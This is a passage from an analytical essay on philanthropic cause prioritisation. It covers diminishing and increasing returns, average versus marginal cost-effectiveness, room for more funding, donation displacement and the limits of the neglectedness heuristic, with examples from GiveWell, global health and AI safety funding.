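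Smaller units show the opposite pattern. *Research groups* examined teams that usually had one senior scientist in charge, and found that doubling a team's size less than doubled its number of papers. This may be because the senior scientist contributes more than anyone who joins later. *Economies of scale and scope in publicly funded biomedical and health research* reviews 42 papers that each reached one overall conclusion on the question. Fifteen found increasing returns, nine found diminishing returns, and the rest found constant returns, a rise followed by a fall, or no clear answer. Nine of the fifteen concerned whole universities or institutes, while papers on research teams were evenly split, with three finding increasing returns and three finding diminishing returns. Increasing returns of this kind may come from sharing buildings and equipment, which benefits large organizations whether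 or not their field is new.

None of these studies compared a new field that received extra money with a similar one that did not, though that comparison would be the most useful to a donor. Given their results, strongly increasing returns are unlikely in established fields but still possible in fields where only a handful of people work.

### How long the rising part lasts

Todd thought that returns in an organisation might start to diminish only after hundreds of hires. But a field can have diminishing returns while each organisation in it still gains from growing. According to the same nonprofit's guide to comparing problems, increasing returns are likely mainly within organisations. The guide says they are possible for whole problem areas only at very small scales, and doubtful even there, because the first work on a problem is also useful for showing whether more is worthwhile.

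In ordinary markets, competition pushes firms out of the range where returns are still increasing. If a bakery could make cheaper bread by growing, a rival that grew first would undercut it. Charities face less of this pressure because their donors are not the people who benefit, and a charity may stay small only because its founder is bad at raising money. 80,000 Hours treats this as a reason to expect untapped increasing returns in small charities. But weak competition also lets charities survive at the wrong size. Five groups may go on paying the same set-up costs for years when they ought to merge, and a popular charity may grow far past the point where its returns began to fall. A donor therefore can't learn much from size alone about whether a charity's returns are rising or falling.

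Sempere (2026), in *Grow vs stay small for startup nonprofits*, assumes the opposite, that small new charities are by default more cost-effective per dollar and that growth brings diminishing returns. Sempere still thinks growth is worthwhile, because a larger charity does more good in total. Sempere and Todd may disagree partly because they have different examples in mind. Sempere is thinking of charities from Charity Entrepreneurship, which researches ideas and trains founders, so much of their set-up work may already be done when they begin.

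### Where AI safety has stood on the curve

Some years ago, a reader of *A cause can be too neglected* placed AI research at the far left of the curve, because nobody was yet building anything like a dangerous AI and papers could only inform more papers. This fairly described the field's first decade. The Future of Humanity Institute opened at Oxford in 2005, and the organisation now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute turned to AI risk in the same year. Until 2014 the field had a few researchers, almost no grants and no advanced systems to experiment on.

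Larger sums came after a conference in Puerto Rico in January 2015. Open Philanthropy's yearly spending on technical safety rose from $1.2 million in 2015 to $43 million in 2017, though $30 million of the 2017 total was a single grant to OpenAI. Early work had attracted later resources, as in Muehlhauser's cases, but rapid progress in AI would probably have drawn some of that money anyway.

Individual research directions then developed very differently. In 2017 researchers published an influential method for training AI on people's judgements of its behaviour. Companies later used it to build commercial chatbots, and yearly papers on this and related methods rose from 25 in 2021 to 1,777 in 2025. Much of that later effort went into improving products, so a donor could not count all of it as a return to safety. Interpretability, the study of how models work internally, grew from 69 papers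 to 657 over the same period with only about $1 million in identifiable grants, partly because companies paid for the work themselves. Agent foundations, the mathematical study of idealised agents, was among the earliest directions and shrank when attention moved to language models. The initial investment in it has not led to increasing returns so far.

In 2024 people founded at least 24 AI safety organisations, more than in any previous year, and many had between one and five staff. Data for recent years are more complete, which exaggerates the increase. Todd warned against this pattern, and such groups are smaller than the lowest critical mass that Kenna and Berche found for computer science. The comparison is loose, because small safety groups can collaborate with each other and with universities, and their staff counts don't include these collaborators.

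The field now has mentors, shared methods, established funders and capable models to study, so set-up costs no longer give much reason to expect increasing returns from funding the field as a whole. They may still matter for a new direction within it, although that direction can borrow people and tools that researchers lacked in 2005. Testing models for dangerous abilities had almost no identifiable grants of its own before 2024, then attracted about $97 million in grants and government budgets, nearly all of it within two years. A donor relying on 2023 funding figures would soon have underestimated how crowded that direction was.

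## How do average and marginal cost-effectiveness differ?

Donors often compare causes by dividing past results by past budgets, because these figures are easier to find than forecasts. This gives the average return, but the effect of a new gift depends on the marginal return. The difference between the two depends on the shape of the returns function and on how much money the cause already has.

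Take the logarithmic function B(x) = k ln(1 + x), where x is resources in millions of dollars. (Adding 1 inside the logarithm makes the good done zero when resources are zero.) The average return is k ln(1 + x)/x and the marginal return is k/(1 + x). If k is 1,000 lives, the figures are:

| Resources | Average return (lives per $1 million) | Marginal return (lives per $1 million) | Average ÷ marginal |
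|---|---|---|---|
| $1 million | 693 | 500 | 1.4 |
| $10 million | 240 | 91 | 2.6 |
| $100 million | 46 | 9.9 | 4.7 |
| $1 billion | 6.9 | 1.0 | 6.9 |

When a cause has $100 million in funding, a donor who relied on the average effect of past spending would overestimate the effect of a gift by a factor of 4.7. The overestimate is larger for causes with more funding. If two causes share this function, and one has $10 million while the other has $1 billion, the one with less funding is 91 times as cost-effective at the margin but only 35 times on average.

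If the marginal return at spending level x is proportional to x^(−η), with η below 1, the average return is always 1/(1 − η) times the marginal return. *Pareto distributed opportunities imply isoelastic utility* reports that Open Philanthropy used an η of 0.375 for GiveWell's recommendations, which gives a ratio of 1.6. If every cause had the same η, ranking causes by average return would put them in the same order as ranking them by marginal return, but the two orders can differ when the ratio varies between causes.

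### Two causes that change places

Suppose cause A follows the logarithmic function above and cause B saves 20 lives per $1 million at any level of funding. Each receives $100 million a year.

| | Cause A | Cause B |
|---|---|---|
| Lives saved | 4,615 | 2,000 |
| Average return (lives per $1 million) | 46 | 20 |
| Marginal return (lives per $1 million) | 9.9 | 20 |

Cause A's average cost-effectiveness is more than twice cause B's, but the next $1 million does twice as much good in cause B. Moving $51 million from A to B would save about 700 fewer lives in A and 1,020 more in B. The marginal returns would then be equal, so there would be no reason to move more. Cause A's average would have risen to 80 lives per $1 million, so a donor who looked only at averages would think the transfer had been a serious mistake.

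Averages can also underestimate what a gift will do. In the S-shaped example for new research fields, a field with $500,000 and a field with $2 million both average 40 units of good per $1 million, but the marginal return is 64 units per $1 million in the smaller field and 16 in the larger one. The average return rises with funding while the marginal return is above it and falls once the marginal return is below it.

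A donor with data for two budgets can roughly estimate marginal cost-effectiveness by dividing the change in results by the change in spending. If a charity saved 1,000 lives with $10 million one year and 1,300 with $14 million the next, the extra money saved 75 lives per $1 million, compared with an average of about 93 in the second year. The estimate depends on the assumption that nothing else changed between the two years.

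For a small organisation, it may be easier to look at what the next employee would do. The grantmaker Basnak, who funds groups that raise money for effective charities, says that these groups spend mainly on staff and that grantmakers often think about specific roles instead of a smooth curve. A group that grows from two employees to four might hire an adviser to very wealthy donors, whom it could not reach before. These groups often put off such hires because the payoff is uncertain and money is scarce, so they don't always spend their first dollars on the best things.

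### Averages that guide gifts

GiveWell publishes average figures to guide individual donors, although it allocates its own grants by marginal ones. Across the grants it made to its top charities from 2022 to 2024, it puts the average cost of saving a life at $5,500 for malaria nets, $4,500 for incentives to vaccinate children, $4,000 for malaria medicine and $3,500 for vitamin A. Individual grants can differ widely from these averages. Two grants for malaria medicine in March 2024 had estimated costs of about $3,500 per life in Borno, Nigeria, and $6,500 in Togo.

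GiveWell (2021) explains the difference with an imaginary bed net programme. The first $1 million goes to the areas with the most malaria and saves 200 lives at $5,000 each. The next $2 million goes to areas with less malaria and saves 250 lives at $8,000 each. The average cost is about $6,700 per life, but a donor who gives after the first $1 million pays $8,000 per life.

Ideally, GiveWell would show donors the cost at the next place on the list and change the figure once that place had enough money. It decided against this because the figures would keep changing and take a lot of work to maintain. It would also be unclear which donation counts as marginal. If the best country needs $5 million and GiveWell expects donors to give $7.5 million, the marginal dollar goes to the second country from the start. GiveWell would then never show the figure for the best country, even though donations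 would fund work there.

These reasons are sensible, and GiveWell warns donors not to treat the charity with the lowest average cost as the best place to give. But the published figures probably overstate how much new gifts will achieve, because GiveWell expects future grants to be less cost-effective than past ones, especially if its funding grows quickly.

GiveWell's funding has since grown quickly. GiveWell (2026) estimates that its $418 million of grants in 2025 did 16 times as much good per dollar, on average, as its benchmark, which represents giving cash to people in poverty. It generally considered opportunities that were at least 8 times as cost-effective as the benchmark. In 2026 it lowered that bar to 6 times and expected its grants for the year to approach or exceed $1 billion. Because GiveWell sets the bar where it expects to be able to fund everything above it, extra money mostly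 pays for opportunities near the bar. A donor who expected those opportunities to match the 2025 average would overestimate their cost-effectiveness by a factor of up to 2.7.

### Room for more funding

An organisation's room for more funding is the amount it could still receive before its marginal return falls below a chosen standard. GiveWell was already asking charities about this in 2009. GiveWell's *An essential question that no one is asking charities* gives the example of Smile Train, which paid doctors to repair cleft lips and appeared to have more money than its available doctors could use. Over half of its funds went to other activities, including research and grants to other organisations. Aravind, an Indian eye hospital system, funded free surgery with fees from paying patients and used donations for items such as spectacles and food. Both organisations could truthfully advertise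 an excellent programme even though further donations would not expand it.

Earmarking a gift for a charity's best programme often doesn't help. If the charity already planned to spend more than that amount from its general funds on the programme, it can move an equal amount elsewhere. GiveWell therefore thinks earmarking can work only when the programme has no general funds for the gift to replace.

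How much more funding an organisation has room for depends heavily on how cost-effective donors require it to be. Cause A, which already has $100 million, has room for another $99 million if donors want at least 5 lives per $1 million, $24 million if they want at least 8, and nothing if they want at least 10. In practice, GiveWell's *Scaling Our Impact, with Support from a $1 Billion Commitment* (2026) estimates that lowering its cost-effectiveness bar from 8 to 6 may lead to about $90 million in grants that year that GiveWell might not otherwise have made.

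Dalton distinguishes two ways of modelling how the value of extra money changes as an organisation's funding grows. A funding gap is the difference between the money an organisation has and the amount at which it has no more room for funding. This model suits donors who want a single number, but it can lead them to think that money is very useful up to that amount and nearly useless afterwards. A returns function shows the returns at every level of funding, so readers can apply any standard of cost-effectiveness to it.

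Dalton and Cotton-Barratt (2017), in *Selecting the appropriate model for diminishing returns*, prefer returns functions because they think returns generally diminish smoothly. They argue that money keeps some value even when an organisation can't expand. The organisation can save it and so need less next year, when donors can give to something else that is almost as good. A reader asked why donors shouldn't give to that other thing straight away. Cotton-Barratt replied that the argument was only meant to show that the value of a gift doesn't suddenly drop, not that the first organisation remains the best choice.

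Another reader objected that an evaluator who has studied a charity's budget may know where a real drop in returns occurs. In GiveWell's net example, the marginal return falls from 200 lives per $1 million to 125 as soon as the first area has enough nets. Dalton doubted that GiveWell's charities had such sharp drops. Even with a sharp drop, a donor who doesn't know how much the charity will raise faces a smoother curve. If there is a 50% chance that the first area still needs money, the expected return is about 163 lives per $1 million, and it changes gradually with that chance. So an evaluator who knows the budget can reasonably use a funding gap where an outsider should use a smooth returns function.

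### When another donor would have paid

Even a correct marginal return for a programme can overstate what a gift to it achieves, because other funders may give less in response. The full product behind Budolfson and Spears's hidden zero problem, which gives the good done per dollar donated, is:

(change in good ÷ change in activity) × (change in activity ÷ change in budget) × (change in budget ÷ change in donation)

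Charity rankings may measure the first two factors well but fail to show when the third is zero. The third could even be negative, for instance if a gift led a government to withdraw more funding than the donor gave.

A 2016 essay published by IEET, a think tank on technology and ethics, argued that an individual's gift to a charity recommended by effective altruists often had little or no effect, because other donors would usually cover the charity's needs. These charities could use only a limited amount of money. Large donors such as Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, had far more than the charities needed and followed the same recommendations or similar evidence.

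The usual reply is that the large donor still has the money it saved. In GiveWell's example, it has $15 million, a vitamin A programme needs $5 million, and the next best option, a net programme, needs $20 million. If someone gives $50 to the vitamin A programme, GiveWell moves $50 of its own money to nets. The gift therefore buys $50 worth of nets, which does less good than the donor expected but still a substantial amount.

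In general, let m be the marginal return of the chosen programme, d the share of the gift that other funders offset, and a the good they do per dollar with the money they save. The good done per dollar is then

(1 − d)m + da

If extra spending on a program is worth 16 times GiveWell's benchmark, but 90% of a gift to it displaces money that other funders then spend elsewhere at 6 times the benchmark, the gift is worth 7 times the benchmark. If the other funders never spend the money they save, the gift is worth 1.6 times the benchmark. How much displacement reduces a gift's value therefore depends mainly on what other funders do with that money, and Budolfson and Spears's zero in the third factor implies a worthless gift only when those funders do nothing useful with it.

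Flynn-Do (2022), writing for the adviser Founders Pledge, accounts for displacement by treating everyone who gives effectively as a single donor. An extra dollar then pays for the next best thing on their common list, whichever charity receives it. This is a good approximation among funders with similar goals, but it works badly if the displaced funder cares about other things, because the money may go to a project that the original donor considers worthless.

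A large funder could avoid displacing small gifts by promising to pay only a fixed share of each funding gap. *GiveWell and partial funding* objects to this, partly because Good Ventures is so large that its fair share might be over 80% rather than half. GiveWell had raised the ethical concern that if a large funder filled every gap, small donors might go on believing that their gifts saved lives at the published price. The essay rejects this concern, but it is reasonable if nobody tells donors about the displacement. GiveWell now tells them, and it publishes estimates for its grants instead of individual donations because it can't trace where a displaced donation ends up.

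### Estimating the marginal return directly

The product of scale, solvability and neglectedness is the marginal return, so some people in effective altruism argue that anyone who can estimate that return directly should skip the three factors. An analyst can estimate what $1 million of bed nets will achieve in one region without knowing the total burden of malaria or how much the world spends on it. Estimating directly also doesn't require assuming that returns diminish.

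It also avoids having to decide where one problem ends and another begins. Suppose helping any poor person costs the same and does the same good. Someone could define helping one particular person, who receives no aid, as a separate cause. That cause would be infinitely neglected under the three-factor method, though a dollar would do no more good there than for the person's neighbours.

Supporters of the three factors reply that the factors are sometimes easier to estimate than the effect of extra money. Most people couldn't say what an extra $1,000 would do for AI safety research, but they might have a view on how good a solution would be, how much progress would come from doubling the field, and how much the field spends now. Critics answer that estimating the effect of a doubling already requires some idea of how much a solution would cost, which also lets you estimate the effect of $1,000.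 They are right, but separate estimates are still easier to check and help two people find out where they disagree.

Some direct estimates are averages. The economist Lant Pritchett put the cost of employing all the world's economists for fifty years at about $300 billion, and the extra output from China's change of economic strategy at $14 trillion. If economists had made that change even four percentage points more likely, they would have produced more per dollar than a well-studied programme for poor households that returned $1.72 for each dollar spent. But this calculation divides the benefit by the cost of the whole profession, and the next economist might achieve much less. Jason Matheny's estimate that a $20 billion asteroid defence system would save lives for $2.50 each is similarly limited, because it applies to someone who can pay for the whole system, not to someone deciding whether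 to add $1 million to it.

Even good direct estimates are uncertain. GiveWell treats them as the most important input to its grant decisions but calls them extremely rough, and relies on other evidence when two estimates are close. New research led it to conclude that GiveDirectly's cash transfers, which it had used as its benchmark, were three to four times as cost-effective as it had thought. An error of that size is tolerable when options differ by a factor of ten or more. A direct estimate for a new research field could be wrong by far more, so the amount of money already in the field may still be useful evidence.

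### Gifts that lower the marginal return

The opposite mistake is to apply a marginal figure to a very large gift. A gift of G million dollars to a cause with logarithmic returns does k ln((1 + x + G)/(1 + x)) units of good. For cause A, with its $100 million, the two calculations compare as follows:

| Gift | Marginal return × gift | Lives the gift would save |
|---|---|---|
| $1 million | 9.9 | 9.9 |
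| $100 million | 990 | 688 |
| $1 billion | 9,901 | 2,389 |

The marginal figure is accurate for the smallest gift but too high by a factor of four for the largest. A large donor needs the average return over the part of the curve that the gift covers.

*A drowning child is hard to find* discusses an extreme case in which an annual funding gap of $50 billion could be filled by saving ten million lives a year at $5,000 each. The essay argues that the true number is almost certainly much smaller, because many of the diseases involved have no cheap treatment that charities can give to everyone. That is a good reason not to assume that all ten million lives could be saved for $5,000 each, but the next donor may still be able to save a life at that price.

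In July 2026, Coefficient Giving made a gift large enough for this to matter, raising its 2026 allocation to GiveWell's recommendations from $175 million to $1 billion. It had set the original amount in December 2025, when it thought $175 million would roughly equalise the two organisations' cost-effectiveness bars. Its announcement, *Increasing Our 2026 Allocation to GiveWell’s Recommendations to $1 Billion* (2026), warned other donors that the marginal cost-effectiveness of GiveWell's grants would be lower than in the past couple of years.

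Open Philanthropy's old exponent of 0.375 gives a rough idea of how much returns fall as spending grows. If GiveWell's grants grow from $418 million to $1 billion and the marginal return starts at 8 times the benchmark, it falls to about 5.8 times. The additional $582 million averages 6.7 times the benchmark, so using 8 for the whole increase would overstate its value by about 20%, a modest error for such a large sum. With logarithmic returns, the marginal return would fall to 3.3 times the benchmark.

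GiveWell's new bar of 6 is close to the first prediction, but this is a weak test of the model. GiveWell had lowered the bar before Coefficient Giving announced the increase, and may lower it again. Its research team had also grown from 38 to 79 people in two years and was finding more opportunities, while cuts in foreign aid had created new gaps. These changes raise the marginal return at a given level of funding.

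At the same time, Coefficient Giving halved the bar for its own global health and wellbeing grants, to a level it considers equal to about 4.5 on GiveWell's scale. If both bars are accurate, a dollar moved from the weakest of those grants to GiveWell would do about a third more good. Coefficient Giving says it will consider raising its own bar or moving more money to GiveWell if GiveWell doesn't lower its bar further.

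## Does low spending on a cause predict high marginal impact?

A cause's budget depends on how much other funders chose to give it. If they chose well, a cause may have a small budget because it offers few good opportunities. Low spending would then be weak evidence about how much good the next dollar will do, even if returns diminish in every cause.

### How informed funders remove the advantage

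Suppose all other funders share the donor's values, know as much as the donor, and give wherever the next dollar does the most good. Whenever one cause had a higher marginal return than another, they would move money into it until the two returns were equal. Every funded cause would then have the same marginal return, and the unfunded causes would be those where even the first dollar did less good than that.

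In the example below, four causes share $100 million. Spending x million dollars on a cause does k ln(x) units of good, so the marginal return is k/x units per $1 million. A cause has a higher k if it is more important or easier to make progress on.

| Cause | k | Random funding | Marginal return | Informed funding | Marginal return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | $20 million | 0.5 | $10 million | 1 |
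| B | 20 | $40 million | 0.5 | $20 million | 1 |
| C | 30 | $10 million | 3 | $30 million | 1 |
| D | 40 | $30 million | 1.3 | $40 million | 1 |

When funding is random, the two causes with less money have an average marginal return of 1.75, compared with 0.92 for the other two, so the neglectedness heuristic works. When funders are informed, the donor does the same amount of good whichever cause they pick. Informed funders would give nothing to a fifth cause whose best opportunity did only 0.4 units of good per $1 million, so the most neglected cause would also be the worst one to fund.

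Real funders fall somewhere between these extremes. To model them, split k into v, the importance and solvability that the donor can see, and u, whatever the donor has missed. On average u is zero. If N is neglectedness, or 1/x, the expected marginal return of a cause is

(v + average u among causes with the same v and N) × N

If other funders' choices are unrelated to u, the average u is zero and the expected marginal return is vN, so doubling N doubles it. If other funders have noticed some of what the donor missed, crowded causes tend to be better than they look and neglected ones worse, so the expected return rises more slowly than N. If those funders know everything and share the donor's values, v + u is proportional to x, so the marginal return, (v + u)N, is the same for every cause.

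If two causes look equally good but one gets far more money, the difference in funding is itself some evidence that they are not equally good. This weakens the usual defense of the neglectedness heuristic, that it applies only when other things are equal, because a donor can match causes only on how good they look.

How much this matters depends on how closely funding follows hidden quality. Suppose the donor is choosing between a $10 million cause and a $1 billion cause, and that k tends to be proportional to x^β among causes that look alike.

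| β | k of a cause with ten times the funding | Advantage of the $10 million cause |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | the same | 100 times |
| 0.25 | 1.8 times as high | 32 times |
| 0.5 | 3.2 times as high | 10 times |
| 1 | 10 times as high | none |

Under logarithmic returns, other funders therefore have to be very well informed to remove the whole advantage, but moderately informed funders remove most of it. When returns diminish more slowly, funders need less information to remove all of it. For example, if η is 0.5, a β of 0.5 leaves no advantage.

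In the three-factor formula, this effect belongs under solvability, because a doubling of resources should achieve less in a cause that informed funders have avoided. Early published scores for well-known problems varied little in solvability, so neglected problems came out far ahead. Someone who takes the selection argument seriously should expect a neglected problem to be less solvable unless they find evidence that it is an exception.

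### How well informed are other funders?

GiveWell's *Broad market efficiency* (2013) compares philanthropy with financial markets, where traders spot profitable opportunities so quickly that outsiders can rarely beat them. It suggests a "broad market" in which people earn rewards, not always money, for doing good. The more efficient this market is, the more suspicious a donor should be of an apparently excellent cause that nobody funds.

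*How efficient is the charitable market* guesses that charity is far less efficient than finance, and there are good reasons to agree. Investors can get rich by finding undervalued shares, but donors get no such reward for finding undervalued causes. A low share price also usually means that many experts have looked at the company and judged its prospects to be poor. A cause with a low budget may never have been studied seriously, and a donor who has spent a month studying it may know more about it than almost anyone else.

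Funders left a very good opportunity open in childhood vaccination. According to 80,000 Hours' *How to choose which world problem to focus on*, expanding coverage in sub-Saharan Africa in the 2000s would have saved a life for about $300 in today's money. The cheapest programmes now cost around $3,000 per life saved, and organisations such as Gavi, which funds vaccines in poor countries, have funded most of the vaccination opportunities. The two figures come from different sources with different methods, and people remember vaccination because it turned out well. Still, a tenfold gap is hard to explain if funders were already equalising marginal returns.

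The heuristic relies on people being better at choosing within causes than between them. If they chose badly within causes, the best opportunities in a crowded field might still be open, and a field would attract more spending because it merited more if they chose well between causes. The assumption is plausible because a malaria charity, for example, has data on where malaria is worst, but its founders may never have compared malaria with other causes.

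People can also choose poorly within a cause. A critic of the heuristic found that four of the 76 UK-based animal charities listed on Wikipedia seemed to focus on factory farming, which many effective altruists consider by far the most important current problem in the area. So people in a well-funded field can still neglect its best work. If they choose projects at random, they still use up some of the best ones by chance. This harms a newcomer who can recognise good projects, because fewer remain, but not one who also chooses at random, because the average quality of the remaining projects is unchanged.

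### Neglect for reasons unrelated to impact

The selection argument also suggests that a better rule is to look for causes that are neglected for reasons unrelated to how much good they do. 80,000 Hours accepts that neglectedness is a good proxy only if others neglect the problem "for bad reasons". The clearest such reason is that they care less about the beneficiaries than the donor does.

In the next example, other funders are perfectly informed but give animals a tenth of the weight the donor does. They fund each cause in proportion to k times the weight they give its beneficiaries.

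| Cause | k by the donor's values | Others' weight | Funding | Marginal return by the donor's values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human cause 1 | 40 | 1 | $40 million | 1 |
| Human cause 2 | 2 | 1 | $2 million | 1 |
| Animal cause 1 | 40 | 0.1 | $4 million | 10 |
| Animal cause 2 | 10 | 0.1 | $1 million | 10 |

A donor who chose by smaller budget alone would pick human cause 2 over animal cause 1, and do a tenth as much good. Within each group, budgets don't help the donor predict marginal returns, because they follow k exactly, but the difference in values predicts those returns perfectly. In the model above, using this difference means predicting N from it alone and ignoring the rest of the variation in funding, some of which reflects what other funders know. The expected marginal return then rises with predicted neglectedness as fast as it would under random funding.

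The factor of ten in the table is the K from 80,000 Hours' argument that caring K times more about something than society does gives about K times the impact. To estimate K, the organisation suggests looking at simple trade-offs people already make. For example, if a disaster would destroy $1 billion of property and kill a thousand people, we can use what society pays elsewhere to protect property and save lives to estimate how much it should care about preventing the disaster. If society spends much less than that on prevention, something other than its values is keeping spending down.

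Biases can also keep spending down. In 1987, people gave more than $700,000 to help a girl who had fallen into a well in Texas. Malaria now kills more than 1,000 children a day, but these deaths rarely make the news. 80,000 Hours expects people to neglect problems without a relatable victim, causes that seem weird, and unlikely disasters that have not happened recently. It expects the greatest neglect where the political and economic system does least to protect those affected, such as animals and future generations.

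*Everything is neglected* recommends looking for neglected causes at the edge of one's moral circle, the group of beings whose interests one takes into account. Someone who cares about people abroad as well as at home will usually find the people abroad more neglected. This is useful advice, but beings are often at the edge because the donor is unsure about them. A comment on the essay estimates that a programme to stun shrimps before slaughter raises welfare between 0.0017 and 1,670 times as cost-effectively as leading global health charities, depending on how an animal's capacity for welfare varies with its number of neurons. No difference in funding between the two causes could settle which is better when the estimates span a factor of about a million. If the donor doubts whether shrimps feel anything, research on that question might help more than giving to either cause.

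The reason for neglect also affects what kind of work is useful. If people neglect a cause because they don't care about the beneficiaries, the neglect may last for decades, and a donor may have to keep paying for the work directly. If they neglect it because they reason poorly about risk, the neglect is less likely to last, because the people at risk have an interest in correcting the mistake. Society gave more resources to climate change and AI, for example, as the dangers became more visible. In such cases, a donor may do the most good by drawing attention to the problem early and leaving much of the later work to others.

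No obvious bias explains why some problems are neglected. For example, better forecasting and better ways to prevent wars would bring academics prestige and governments large benefits. If little work goes into them anyway, one possible reason is that progress is very hard. A donor might still support them because the stakes are high, but should not treat the low spending as another reason to do so.

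### What the evidence for diminishing returns adds

Defenders of the heuristic have answered the selection argument with various kinds of evidence that returns diminish. Much of it shows how returns change within a cause, which is compatible with the selection argument.

The arguments in this group from the varying difficulty of problems and from long-run research productivity show why a field's best opportunities run out, but not whether a field with little money had good ones to begin with. Another argument has the same limitation. Health programmes differ enormously in cost-effectiveness, so a funder who starts with the best and works down will see returns fall. But returns fall this way only for funders who can identify the best programmes, and such funders would also be good at choosing between causes.

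Limits on total benefit give a more general reason for returns to diminish eventually. There may be special opportunities to save a life for $100, but there cannot be a trillion dollars' worth of them, since that would save 10 billion lives, more than there are people. Likewise, the risk of human extinction cannot fall below zero. So no extremely good opportunity can absorb unlimited money. But a cause with $10 million is usually nowhere near its limit, so we can infer almost nothing about its returns from the fact that a limit exists.

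Research on politics comes closer to what a donor needs, because it compares different contests. Studies of lobbying find that it works better on issues that get little public attention. Some studies of campaign spending find that advertising affects who wins primaries and local races, but find no effect in general elections. These results give limited support to the heuristic as a guide to which contest to enter, though they don't show that the second dollar does less than the first in the same contest. The support is limited because public attention is not the same as spending, and voters in a general election already know more about the candidates.

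Social movements can have constant returns even when their growth compounds because new members recruit others. If each recruit brings in half a recruit on average, each person recruited directly adds two members in the end. This doubles the value of recruitment whatever the movement's size. Returns increase only if the next member costs less to recruit as the movement grows.

The most direct evidence would be a record of how causes chosen for their neglectedness turned out. Defenders mention past successes, but these need to be compared with the failures and with similar bets on crowded causes. They also say that the people who achieved these successes looked into why each cause was neglected, so the record supports the improved rule more than the simple one. Crowded fields have produced successes too. A reader of *Everything is neglected* points out that advisers to individual donors could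 achieve so much in global health because others had already researched it heavily, but nobody had ranked the results for those donors.

Some people value neglected causes for what a donor can learn from them. A first study of an obscure problem may reveal a great opportunity, while another study of a familiar one usually changes little. But donors who test many new ideas and fund whichever does best in its first study will fund some whose results were flukes. Information can be worth more in a crowded field because more money depends on it. If a study has a 5% chance of redirecting a tenth of a field's spending, it redirects $5 million in expectation in a $1 billion field and $50,000 in a $10 million field.

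### Where a cause begins and ends

A donor who trusts the heuristic still has to decide what counts as one cause. Oesterheld lists this among the complications in judging neglectedness, along with future spending, differences between returns curves and double counting.

Splitting a cause into parts makes each part look more neglected without changing anything in the world. Suppose a 1% increase in resources always solves 0.1% of a problem, and a donor has $100,000.

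| Definition of the cause | Good done by a full solution | Yearly spending | Increase from the gift | Good done by the gift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole field | 1,000 | $100 million | 0.1% | 0.1 |
| One of ten equal parts | 100 | $10 million | 1% | 0.1 |
| A part with a tenth of the benefit and a hundredth of the money | 100 | $1 million | 10% | 1 |

One of ten equal parts is ten times as neglected as the whole field, but its scale is a tenth as large, so the gift does the same good. Splitting a cause is useful when the parts differ, as in the last row, because an opportunity ten times better than average can't be seen in the figures for the whole field. 80,000 Hours warns that a carefully chosen narrow problem will tend to look better than a broad one for this reason. Malaria will look more pressing than global health, and health in Kenya more pressing than health in Costa Rica. These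 differences are real, but comparing malaria with all of education would be unfair, because education has promising parts too.

Merging causes can also mislead donors. Suppose a project to vaccinate 100 people is redefined to include another 100,000 in a war zone where nobody can reach them. The scale of the problem grows about a thousandfold, while the spending counted toward it barely rises. An analyst who relies on the rule of thumb that solvability varies by at most a factor of 100 will conclude that the project has become at least ten times better, though the money will go to the same 100 people. This mistake is easy to make with broad, speculative problems, such as how humanity should eventually share out resources in space, because nothing people can do now may be able to bring about most of the imagined benefit. Analysts can avoid it by counting only the part of the problem that the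 available work could affect.

*There can be highly neglected solutions to less-neglected problems* proposes measuring the resources that go to a particular solution instead of the whole problem. This helps when a new method opens up opportunities that older ones could not reach. Fracking, for example, made more natural gas accessible, so it made sense to measure its potential by that gas rather than by all the gas in the ground. But a new solution may add little if other methods have already dealt with the easy cases. A new malaria drug could have no funding and still add little where nets and existing drugs work well.

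Analysts also tend to overlook some spending. They know their own country and professional circle best, they may count donations but not volunteers, and an approach that seems new may be one that others tried and abandoned. Comparing two causes by one part of the data, such as American spending in 2023, works only if that part is the same share of the total for both.

Future spending on a cause can affect marginal returns as much as present spending. Suppose a research cause has received $10 million so far but will have received $1 billion by the time anyone needs the results. Under the logarithmic law, an extra $1 million given today mostly adds to that final total, so its marginal return is about a hundredth of what one would estimate from the present total. The gift can be worth more if it produces results sooner or influences how the later money is spent. 80,000 Hours has no general method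 for taking future spending into account, but advises users to consider how resources are likely to change and not to give any area an extreme neglectedness score.

Causes can also need very different amounts of work. A global system for preventing war would take far more work than eliminating one parasitic disease, so its returns should fall more slowly as money comes in. Suppose the marginal return is 1/(1 + x/L), where x is the money already spent and L indicates how much useful work there is. A cause with $1 billion and an L of $10 billion has a marginal return of 0.91, while a cause with $10 million and an L of $10 million has a marginal return of 0.5. The better-funded cause is the better choice because its funders have paid for a much smaller share of the useful work.

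Finally, analysts can count crowdedness twice. They may give a well-funded problem a low solvability score because others have taken the easy opportunities, and then also divide by its large budget. Under logarithmic returns, the division already accounts for the lost opportunities. Oesterheld adds that the formula is exact only under idealised definitions of its factors, which are probably not the ones people have in mind when they use it.

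### Objections to the formula

Critics object to including neglectedness in the formula. One objection is that the formula is undefined when a cause has no resources, though 80,000 Hours avoids this in practice by assuming a minimum. Another is that the percentage by which a gift increases a cause's resources depends on what other people gave. A $100 gift to a cause with $100,000 increases its resources by 0.1%, while a $200 gift to a cause with $1 million increases them by 0.02%. Critics see no reason why this percentage should matter to how much good a gift does.

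Defenders reply that solvability is an elasticity, so it has to be multiplied by the percentage increase in resources. This is algebraically correct, but the objection still shows that neglectedness is not a merit in itself and that the formula is only as good as the elasticity put into it. Critics propose using a cause's history to estimate how quickly its returns have fallen, instead of assuming the same rate for every cause. This would be an improvement for the few causes that have good records.

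Critics also make the more practical complaint that people use the heuristic to dismiss causes they have not investigated, when even a brief investigation would give stronger evidence. A profile of climate change listed the US government's $8 billion a year of direct spending among the arguments against working on it. The critics say an entrepreneur would hardly treat a large flow of money into an industry as a reason to stay out. Entrepreneurs do worry about competitors, but they would also look for gaps the competitors had left. 80,000 Hours does not rely on its scores alone and recommends taking them with "a lot of salt". The scores imply that some problems are 10,000 times more effective to work on than others, but 80,000 Hours doesn't believe the true differences are that large.

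For someone choosing a career, personal fit can outweigh neglectedness. 80,000 Hours estimates that the best performers in a field often have 10 to 100 times the impact of the median, and its scoring system gives up to four points for fit, which represents a factor of 100. The difference in neglectedness between a $10 million cause and a $1 billion one is also a factor of 100. Fit matters much less for donors, because their money has the same effect whoever gives it.

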